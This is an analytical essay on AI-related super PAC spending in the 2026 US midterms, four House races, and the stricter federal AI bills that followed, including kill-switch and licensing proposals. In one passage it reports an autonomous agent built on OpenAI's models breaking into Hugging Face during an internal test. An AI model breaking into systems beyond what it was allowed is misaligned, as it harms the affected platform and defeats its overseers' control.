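Wiener, a California state senator, wrote two of the best-known AI safety bills in the country. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for catastrophic risks and to be able to shut them down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. According to Fortune, AI companies first became seriously involved in elections in 2024.

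Wiener announced his campaign two days after Bores did. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had held the seat since 1987 and hadn't yet said whether she would retire. Neyman thought there was a 60 percent chance she would. He estimated that a donation to Wiener on the day he announced was worth about 75 percent as much as one to Bores on his launch day, and that the two would have been almost equal without the uncertainty about Pelosi's retirement. She announced her retirement in November 2025.

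A donation to a certain winner is worth almost nothing by Neyman's method, so he must have thought Wiener could lose. Forecasters' ratings don't help much in judging how safe Wiener was, because they predict which party will win a seat, and San Francisco was sure to elect a Democrat. Wiener's record suggests he was the favourite. He already represented the city in the state Senate and had written more than 100 state laws. But in May Pelosi endorsed one of his rivals, Connie Chan, a city supervisor also backed by labour unions. In June Wiener and Chan advanced to the general election, and Saikat Chakrabarti, a technology entrepreneur, was eliminated.

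In August Wiener's campaign launched an AI chatbot that parodied Chan and advertised it on billboards, an awkward mistake for an author of AI laws. Pelosi and other Democratic women condemned it as a misuse of technology against a woman of colour, and the campaign withdrew it after five days, according to Head Topics' *Scott Wiener Wins San Francisco Congressional Seat From Nancy Pelosi*. Wiener was a strong candidate in a safe seat, but with Pelosi against him and after the chatbot episode, a reasonable guess for his chance of winning as of early autumn is 75 percent.

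Chan conceded the day after the election. At that point, Wiener led 55 percent to 44 percent with about 57 percent of the vote counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. The Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) quotes a statement in which Chan said she expected the margin to "narrow significantly".

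Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener, according to UA.News. For comparison, J Street, a liberal pro-Israel group, announced a $60,000 ad campaign for him in the primary. The Times of Israel's *Scott Wiener claims Pelosi’s San Francisco seat in US midterms* describes Israel as a central topic of the race, with Chan to Wiener's left.

Chan is unlikely to have become an ally of the AI industry. The unions that supported her belong to a movement that also helps fund Guardrails Alliance. Like Lasher and Bores, she and Wiener probably differed mainly in how hard they would have worked to pass an AI bill. Wiener had twice gotten a major AI safety bill through a legislature. After his win he promised to "rein in the threat of artificial intelligence", though only at the end of a list that included the cost of living, wars and corruption.

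Wiener's race resembles Bores's. Both men had written AI safety laws, and both ran for a safe Democratic seat whose departing long-time member endorsed someone else. Bores lost despite about $19 million of outside support from AI-linked groups, while Wiener won with much less from Public First. The simplest explanation is that Wiener started out much better known, and no super PAC could have made Bores that well known in eight months.

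Wiener also faced no attack comparable to the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against Bores. If the network mainly wanted to take credit for defeats, as Neyman and Smith believed, it had good reason to avoid a probable winner. Wiener wrote SB 1047, and a failed attack on him would have shown other legislators that they could write such a bill, face the industry's spending and still reach Congress. His win without such an attack is less reassuring.

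### Manny Rutinel in Colorado

Rutinel, a state representative from Commerce City, near Denver, was a sponsor of Colorado's 2024 AI law, which was written to protect people from discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions such as hiring and lending. NDTV Profit describes Rutinel and Wiener as the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws. But Colorado's law does not deal with the catastrophic risks that Wiener and Bores wrote their bills to address. Rutinel has worked to regulate AI, but that is weaker evidence that he would make AI safety a leading priority.

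Colorado's 8th District is four years old and was drawn to be competitive. A Democrat won it in 2022, and Republican Gabe Evans took it in 2024 by less than one percentage point. CBS News' *Colorado Democrat Manny Rutinel projected to unseat Republican Congressman Gabe Evans* calls it one of a handful of toss-up districts that could have determined control of the House. Rutinel first had to win the Democratic primary in June, where his main rival was Shannon Bird, also from the state legislature.

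Super PACs spent more than $32 million on the district, making this Colorado's most expensive congressional race of the year, according to KUNC's *Rutinel ousts Evans in decisive 8th District win* (2026). Public First's super PACs supplied at most about 4 percent of that total, because they spent $1.2 million on all the Democrats they supported other than Bores and Foushee. By Snyder's rule, if each side had half of the $32 million, another $1 million would have raised Rutinel's chance of winning by about 1.6 percentage points. The true figure was probably lower, because the rule should also count the candidates' own spending.

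Accounts differ on how much the campaign was about AI. Miller and colleagues write that Rutinel made his support for state AI laws central to his campaign. In his victory statement, Rutinel said families decided the election "at kitchen tables" over the cost of groceries, gas and healthcare (Townhall's *Democrat Manny Rutinel Flips Colorado House Seat Blue*, 2026). Television advertisements accused Rutinel of opportunism and Evans of raising healthcare costs, according to CBS News. Evans talked mostly about the border, public safety and affordability. He also had to defend his vote for new work requirements in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme that covers a quarter of the district's residents (Denver7's *Democrat Manny Rutinel unseats Rep. Gabe Evans in Colorado's 8th Congressional District*).

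These accounts may describe different audiences. A record on AI can attract donors and distinguish a candidate from other Democrats, while most people voting in November are thinking about their household bills. If so, Rutinel's win shows that sponsoring an AI law didn't stop him from winning a competitive seat, but not that voters chose him because of the law.

Rutinel won by 56 percent to 41 in the early count, a gap of more than 32,000 votes. The margin had shifted about 16 points towards the Democrats since 2024, and he had needed a shift of only about one point to win. Democrats were gaining almost everywhere. The Los Angeles Times' *California Democrats crush GOP opponents in first test of new district maps* (2026) reports that the national popular vote had not swung so sharply in a single election cycle since the aftermath of Watergate. The margin moved by about 11 points in Flint's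 Montana district, and Sherrod Brown's margin in the Ohio Senate race improved by about 8 points on his previous one.

Rutinel did better than those comparisons would predict. His campaign, Evans's record or the millions spent on the race could each explain some of the difference. But even if the margin in Colorado had moved only as much as it did in Ohio, Rutinel would still have won by about seven points, so Public First's money almost certainly didn't decide his general election.

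Almost any Democratic nominee would have beaten Evans given the size of the swing, so the primary voters who chose Rutinel in June effectively chose the next member of Congress. At Neyman's figure of $100 a vote, $500,000 would gain 5,000 votes, enough to change the result of many House primaries. Nobody could have known in June how lopsided November would be, but Public First had more reason than the party to spend early because it wanted a particular Democrat.

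The choice between Rutinel and Evans probably mattered more for AI policy than the choice between Rutinel and another Democrat. A win for Evans would have helped keep the House under Republican leaders who wanted to override state AI laws, including Colorado's. Another Democrat would have helped just as much to prevent that, but might have been less interested in writing federal rules.

### Guardrails Alliance

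Two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched Guardrails Alliance in June 2026 to oppose Leading the Future. They had about $5 million and hoped to raise $15 million for the 2026 elections (Constantin 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). But Axios reported that the super PAC's July filing showed less than $400,000 in hand, so most of the $5 million had either already gone out or not yet come in.

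The money comes from technology workers, unions and parents. Wimbish, writing in The American Prospect, names the American Association of University Professors among the funders. Jenkins lists current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Opponents would find it harder to dismiss this coalition as one AI company fighting another, a recurring criticism of Public First.

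The group spent $285,000 supporting Bores in its first week or so. One of its videos told voters that "AI oligarchs" and a major Trump donor were "spending millions to buy this congressional seat". Much the same message had worked for some canvassers for Bores. That message gives voters a reason to distrust the other side's advertising without needing an opinion about AI law.

On October 7 the group announced $1.2 million of advertising against three candidates Leading the Future had backed: Gomez, Flint and Jay Feely, a Republican running for the House in Arizona. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that these digital, YouTube and streaming television advertisements were the group's first general-election purchases. UA.News, summarising TechCrunch, says the group spent more than $1 million on its campaigns against Gomez and Flint. That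 is almost certainly the total for both men, since the group had planned to spend $1.2 million across three races, and would be roughly $500,000 each if split evenly. The group spent another $300,000 supporting Gomez's opponent.

Guardrails Alliance was using Leading the Future's method against the candidates Leading the Future had helped. On the day of the announcement, Guardrails Action, apparently the Alliance's advocacy arm, sent politicians a letter warning of "active, mobilized opposition" if they would not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). If politicians believe such threats, Leading the Future's support becomes less attractive, even when its advertising is free.

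A threat to punish politicians works best when they know how to avoid the punishment. In April the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had asked Gomez, Gottheimer and other Democrats to disown Leading the Future's support. Thirteen other organisations supported its letter, *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026). Guardrails Alliance would need to spare politicians who disowned that support, or they would gain nothing by doing so.

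The group also had too little money to threaten many candidates. It targeted three of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, all three in competitive races. A favourite in a safe seat, such as Gottheimer, had little reason to worry about $500,000 of online advertising. The threat was greatest for candidates already in danger of losing.

### Jimmy Gomez in Los Angeles

Gomez had represented California's 34th District, one of the most Democratic in the state, since 2017. He wasn't safe there, having beaten another Democrat by less than three points in 2022. In the June 2026 primary, he took about 46 percent of the vote. Angela Gonzales-Torres, a 31-year-old former neighbourhood council president, took 30.7 percent, and a Republican came third, according to VoteWiser's *Democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres unseats Jimmy Gomez in LA House race*. Gomez and Gonzales-Torres, both Democrats,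 therefore faced each other in November.

Gomez's position became much worse over the summer. In August the House Ethics Committee said it was reviewing allegations of sexual misconduct, including inappropriate contact with a House staffer, and lawyers for a woman accused him of sexual assault. Gomez denied breaking the law or House rules, and said that he had made mistakes outside his marriage but that his actions were consensual. Fox LA's *California House District 34* (2026) reports that Ballotpedia added the race to its list of battlegrounds on August 28. Guardrails Alliance announced its advertising almost six weeks later.

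Besides the allegations, Gomez faced a challenger, Gonzales-Torres, backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, a left-wing organisation that had been winning city council seats in the area. Fernando Guerra, who directs a Los Angeles research centre at Loyola Marymount University, told the Los Angeles Times that the race would have been competitive "even without the allegations". *Allegations against Rep. Jimmy Gomez fuel momentum for DSA-backed challenger Gonzales-Torres* (2026), the newspaper's long account of the race a week before the vote, covers immigration, housing and pro-Israel money but not AI.

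Gonzales-Torres won by 58.7 percent to 41.3, with 73 percent of the ballots counted. If the same people had voted in June and November, she would have reached only about 54 percent by winning over everyone who had supported the other losing candidates. Gomez must also have lost some of his own June voters or done badly among people who voted only in November. A misconduct inquiry is a more likely reason for either than a few weeks of online ads about his supporters in the AI industry.

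The two candidates' positions on AI are hard to compare. Leading the Future had endorsed Gomez, but it also endorsed Democrats who wanted AI regulation, so its support is weak evidence of how he would have voted. Gonzales-Torres had never served in a legislature and had no voting record on AI. She had promised to refuse super PAC money, though Guardrails Alliance spent some on her behalf. Truthout's *AIPAC-Funded House Dem Loses to DSA-Backed Challenger in California* quotes her victory statement, in which she said Los Angeles did not belong to "Crypto or Big AI". She will probably be hostile to the companies, but that doesn't show she knows what a good AI safety law would require.

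Her win does show why a contest within one party can appeal to a group like Guardrails Alliance. The group could oppose an incumbent without any risk of handing the seat to Republicans, and the winner may hold it for many years. In California such a contest can also take place in November, when more people vote and the incumbent has had several more months to get into trouble.

Other incumbents will learn less about AI money from Gomez's race because he is under investigation. To persuade a congressman considering Leading the Future's help that its endorsement is dangerous, Guardrails Alliance would need to defeat someone without such an obvious weakness, which would cost far more than $800,000.

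### Aaron Flint in Montana

Flint, a veteran and radio host, entered the race in March after the Republican incumbent, Ryan Zinke, unexpectedly decided not to run again. Zinke and Trump endorsed him. Analysts first considered the seat safe for the Republicans, but the Cook Political Report eventually rated it a toss-up, according to KBZK's *Forstag victory sends Montana Democrat to U.S. House*. Leading the Future supported Flint in the primary, when he was the favourite and the seat still looked safe. By October, Guardrails Alliance could attack him in a close race.

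Flint's Democratic opponent was Sam Forstag, a union leader and smokejumper (a firefighter who parachutes into wildfires). Forstag campaigned on the cost of living and won endorsements from former Republican officials, including a former governor. The Flathead Beacon's *Democrat Sam Forstag Declares Victory in Montana’s Western U.S. House Race* (2026) reports that he raised nearly $1 million more than Flint in the final quarter and that both parties' House campaign committees put resources into the race. Trump, Vice President JD Vance and the Speaker of the House travelled to the district to help Flint.

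Forstag beat Flint by about 50 percent to 47. With 95 percent of the ballots counted, he led by about 7,000 votes, according to Montana Public Radio's *Democrat Sam Forstag wins Montana's western district U.S. House seat* (2026). Zinke had won by nearly eight points in 2024. If the district had moved only half as far towards the Democrats, Flint would have won.

This was the closest of the four races, both in the polls and in the final result. Under the earlier assumptions for a general-election toss-up, $500,000 of advertising would have raised Forstag's chance of winning by about half a percentage point if each vote cost $2,500, or by five or six points, a worthwhile gain, if each cost $200. But Forstag's fundraising advantage in one quarter was about twice what Guardrails Alliance probably spent against Flint.

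It is also unclear how much the gain helped AI policy. Forstag was a first-time candidate with no legislative record on AI, and Guardrails Alliance had picked the race because of who supported Flint. Replacing Flint with almost any Democrat was useful for protecting state AI laws, but it did not give the movement another legislator with Wiener's record on AI.

### Where the money could have mattered

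The last row of the table shows the highest cost per vote at which the safety groups' money could account for the whole margin. These figures are based on assumed turnout of 280,000 in San Francisco and 130,000 in Gomez's district. All four results come from incomplete counts.

| | Wiener | Rutinel | Gomez | Flint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat before the spending | Safe Democratic | Toss-up | Safe Democratic | Safe Republican in spring, toss-up by autumn |
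| Candidate's position | Favourite, with a strong rival | About even | In serious trouble from August | About even by October |
| Money from groups that want stricter AI rules | $3 million for him | At most $1.2 million for him | About $500,000 against him and $300,000 for his opponent | About $500,000 against him |
| Result | Won 55–44 | Won 56–41 | Lost 41–59 | Lost 47–50 |
| Difference on AI | Author of two major safety bills against a probable supporter of AI rules | Sponsor of a state AI law against a member of a party whose leaders wanted to override such laws | Incumbent with industry support against a critic of the industry with no legislative record | Candidate with industry support against a newcomer with no legislative record |
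| Price of a vote at which the money equals the margin | About $100 | Less than $40 | About $35 | About $70 |

The spending could have decided the races in Colorado, Los Angeles and Montana only if votes cost less than the $100 each that Neyman assumed for an obscure primary. In San Francisco, $3 million could have decided the race only if votes cost about $100 each, or if the final margin was much smaller than the early one. If the margin shrank to six points, the price in the table would rise to about $180, which is still low for a famous seat in an expensive city.

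The money probably changed none of the four November results, but some of the spending still made sense given what the groups knew beforehand. Spending $3 million on Wiener's race was reasonable because he had perhaps a one-in-four chance of losing, and the movement had few other candidates with a comparable record. Flint's race was more uncertain but mattered less for AI safety. The Colorado general election was uncertain and important, but so many other groups were already funding it that Public First could add little. Its best opportunity there was the June primary.

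Guardrails Alliance could gain more from the defeats of Flint and Gomez than the odds justify, if politicians don't look closely. Thomas told Miller and colleagues that the election showed the "absolute catastrophe" of standing with the technology industry, and UA.News reports that the group will keep opposing candidates whom the industry backs. But if Flint had a 50 percent chance of winning when the advertisements began and Gomez had a 40 percent chance, both would have lost about 30 percent of the time without the group's involvement. The national swing made both losses even more likely, and by 2028 the group may have to choose its targets without such a swing.

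## Whether the spending changed what Congress will consider

Backers of safe candidates had hoped that politicians would come to see AI rules as safe to support. By early December 2026, members of Congress had introduced enough bills and made enough statements to check whether this had happened.

If the spending shifted the Overton window, members should be introducing stricter bills than before. Some sponsors should be members neither network helped, because a member who returns a favour has changed only her own position. Members should also be debating ideas that most of them would once have avoided. These signs could show that the window moved, but they wouldn't identify the cause.

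Bills are a weak measure of what Congress will consider, since a member can introduce one with almost no effort. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Any bill Congress hasn't passed by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### From one compromise to three stricter bills

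In June, Jay Obernolte, the California Republican whom Leading the Future had endorsed, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already brought Trahan a lot of criticism, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The co-chairs include Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported, and Josh Gottheimer, whom Leading the Future endorsed.

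Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). By December, Trahan had revised it, and there were also two stricter proposals.

| Bill | Sponsors | What it would do | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | Obernolte, Trahan, two other Republicans and two other Democrats | Require the largest developers to disclose risks, report incidents and accept outside audits | States could not add duties of their own in these areas |
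| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | Trahan | Create a regulator that could block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws would survive |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet government safety standards | Stronger state laws would survive |
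| MONITOR Act, introduced in December | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require approval before a company releases an advanced model | Stronger state laws would survive |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as the strictest. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. The Commerce Secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

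All three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In June, a Democrat who wanted safety rules accepted a three-year override of state laws to get them. By November, she was proposing to override only weaker state laws.

Licensing, the main idea in the MONITOR Act, is a less clear case. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly argued for licensing powerful models a few years ago, before Washington turned against regulation. Schiff has revived an old proposal, and the Trump administration had already moved partway towards licensing. In *The Flood*, published in July, Leicht described current policy as "a licensing regime by executive fiat".

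Other members have gone further. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Pramila Jayapal would require AI companies to get federal charters and would separate ownership of AI systems from ownership of the infrastructure they run on (Saxena (2026), *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin (2026), *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

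### The president and the promised hearings

Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

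Trump's statements on AI have gone back and forth. In September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). The same month he signed an accord with the heads of the largest AI companies. The accord relied mostly on voluntary measures but did not rule out regulation, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails" (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026), but two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

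The Trump administration has meanwhile become more demanding of AI developers. A White House task force gave the leading ones until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. An advocate of AI rules could reasonably count that as progress, but Trump was not on the ballot, and nothing links his decisions to either network's choice of candidates.

Democrats have also promised hearings. Senator Ed Markey wrote that they would need "to plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. Much of this is explained by the election result, since the party that controls a chamber decides what its committees investigate, and more of it by a scandal over Nvidia and chip exports to China that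 broke five days before the vote. Democrats haven't agreed on how to organise the work. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel in the House to protect their own authority.

### Which sponsors had help from the networks

Maloy is the best example for supporters of the safe-candidate approach. Public First advertised for her, she kept her Utah seat, and she became the only Republican behind the strictest of the three bills. But Public First looks for candidates who already agree with it, so she may have favoured such rules before it helped her. She also had a local reason to support the bill, which she said would "leave room for Utah and other states" to set safeguards (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Kevin Hern and Pete Ricketts, the other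 sitting Republicans whom Public First's super PACs supported, sponsored none of the bills in the table.

Public First's super PACs spent nothing on four Republicans who sponsored AI rules, though its non-profit may have praised some of them. Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin joined the original FRONTIER Act. Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with the Democrat Ted Lieu. That bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its most powerful systems. Mike Lawler joined Gottheimer on a bill for mandatory reviews. Moran also co-chairs a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which started with more than two dozen House members from both parties.

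Leading the Future's support didn't prevent politicians from proposing regulation. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that Think Big, the network's Democratic arm, endorsed Gottheimer and Suhas Subramanyam without spending money on them. Subramanyam co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act. Gottheimer's bill would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release, and they would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations to release them (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). That is stricter than the voluntary testing Trump ordered in June.

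Of the other main sponsors, Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer are not on The New Republic's list of Democrats whom Think Big funded or endorsed, and Schiff was not up for election in 2026. Casar had urged Democrats to refuse money from AI billionaires, so he probably did not propose his bill to win either network's support. Members whom Public First never helped wrote most of the new proposals. That is consistent with a shift in what Congress will consider, but also with Public First having had little to do with that shift.

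### What the dates show

Public hostility to AI came before nearly all of Public First's spending. Weigel reported in November 2025 that Democrats had just won "wherever they campaigned on AI limits", often by promising to make data centers pay more for their electricity. In June 2026, Birnbaum and Allison, in *Data centres to deepfakes*, found resentment in both parties over data centers, power bills and jobs. In October, 64 percent of adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. In the NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In surveys by the polling group Navigator, the share of voters naming AI as a priority rose from 7 to 21 percent.

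These polls are better evidence of what voters think of AI than of how much it affected their votes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The question combined AI with data centers, and people tend to say a topic matters to them when they are asked about it alone. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A politician who is less sceptical of the exit poll may still become more willing to support AI rules.

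The sponsors of bills about testing and shutting down advanced models mostly cited what AI systems had done. Anger about data centers doesn't explain these bills. According to LawAI, Rep. Lori Trahan wrote that she backed the June draft because of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. In July OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, during an internal test. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act followed two days later. In the announcement from Trahan's office, Houchin pointed to a breakout "just this week."

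The two days make the connection look closer than it was. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated July 22, the day after the disclosure, but the bill grew out of the June draft. The Kill Switch Act covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, so the bill might not have covered it. Lieu and Moran had probably already written most of the bill. The breach gave them a good time to introduce it and an argument their colleagues could easily understand.

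Warnings from inside the industry had a more direct effect on some bills. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to help develop ways to control the speed of automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office says the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act "responds directly" to it. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned, saying colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That same week, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that he was glad the biggest companies were asking for regulation. Gottheimer announced his bill five days later.

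By then a group of senators was already negotiating a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published on September 14. That power, one of the most striking in the December bills, was therefore under discussion seven weeks before the election. But the draft would also have overridden state laws. The largest change on preemption came after the vote, when Trahan proposed keeping stronger state laws and Democrats knew they would control both chambers. Many Democrats had rejected preemption in June, so the election gave them the power to act on a view they already held. The AI networks can claim little credit for the new majorities because they spent so little on the general election.

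Alex Bores's supporters had warned that his defeat in the New York primary would scare members of Congress into silence on AI. A month after he lost, members of both parties introduced two bills to regulate advanced AI. The defeat may still have silenced some members, but evidently not Congress as a whole.

The content of the bills also counts against the idea that members took their positions from donors. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic, Public First's best-known funder, had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined tougher legislation on November 30, but Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer had published their outline 11 days earlier. OpenAI, whose president had helped fund Leading the Future, supported the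 FRONTIER Act (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

The order of events can't separate every cause. Some of the people who called for a slowdown also funded the campaigns. Amodei, for example, gave Public First $1 million, according to Axios, and later called for a slowdown. Public First's money and the public's worries also grew during the same months, and both could have made members less afraid of Leading the Future. If a senator spoke up only because of Public First, there would be no visible evidence of it. The spending may have reassured some members, but nobody has identified one who says so, and the other causes are enough to explain most of the new bills.

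### Whether more attention helps AI safety

Anton Leicht doubts that public attention will help either side of the AI safety debate. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, he argues that as voters notice AI, they worry mainly about jobs and children. Politicians respond to those worries, and groups focused on those issues come to lead the opposition to the industry. People concerned about catastrophic risks remain in the coalition but have little influence over its bills. When a bill needs a final concession to pass, the clauses on catastrophic risk are the easiest to cut, because few voters would notice. Supporters of rapid AI development similarly lose influence within their own coalition. Leicht therefore wanted the two camps to make a deal while they still could, trading strong federal safety rules for the preemption of some state laws.

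He also thought a super PAC could take advantage of this weakness. Leading the Future might be unable to stop a popular child safety bill, but it could get the safety testing clause taken out. Partners might then decide that working with AI safety groups brought them trouble. Supporters of strict rules could spend money to protect some legislators, but never all those the industry could threaten.

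Transformer's *A deal not worth making* uses Leicht's prediction against his proposal, arguing that if other concerns are going to drown out catastrophic risks, AI safety advocates will need allies from the wider movement against the industry, and those allies would not forget a deal made behind their backs. Others are more optimistic and reply that greater attention helps whichever side voters agree with. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, told Bloomberg that members would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. Daniel Eth had made a similar prediction before the campaign. Leicht partly accepts this, writing in *The Flood* that once an issue matters enough to voters, the merits of a position outweigh the money.

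The December bills are better for AI safety advocates than Leicht's argument would suggest. All three deal mainly with dangerous models, and none trades protection against them for broad preemption. But his argument is about bills that are close to becoming law, and none of these three is close. The bills with better prospects fit his argument well. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring. The National Law Review expects children's online safety and chip export controls to have the best chances in the next Congress.

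Leicht also criticizes how AI safety groups treat politicians who try to compromise. After the June draft appeared, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. One ended with a vigil for dead children, though the draft contained real safety measures. Leicht suggests that a member who cares about AI safety but disagrees with the movement on other matters might expect the same treatment and keep her ideas to herself. He thinks the New York primary had a similar effect, because every race with AI money in it becomes a fight about AI, which many politicians would rather avoid.

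Trahan returned in July with a bill that several critics of her first draft praised, and one of them called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date", according to Capitol Releases. She strengthened it again in November. House Democrats also elected Lieu, the main sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, to their fourth-highest post, which is hard to reconcile with Leicht's report that party leaders were telling members to avoid the subject.

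But Trahan's Republican partner, Obernolte, who had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to accept preemption, has not signed on to the stronger version, although the two are still talking. Trahan's persistence is also little evidence of whether the advertisements against her deterred other members from making proposals. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht argues that the best chance to pass a law will come between the midterms and the presidential primaries. Supporters of the SAFE AI Act will need at least four Republican senators in that time, and so far its only Republican sponsor is in the House.
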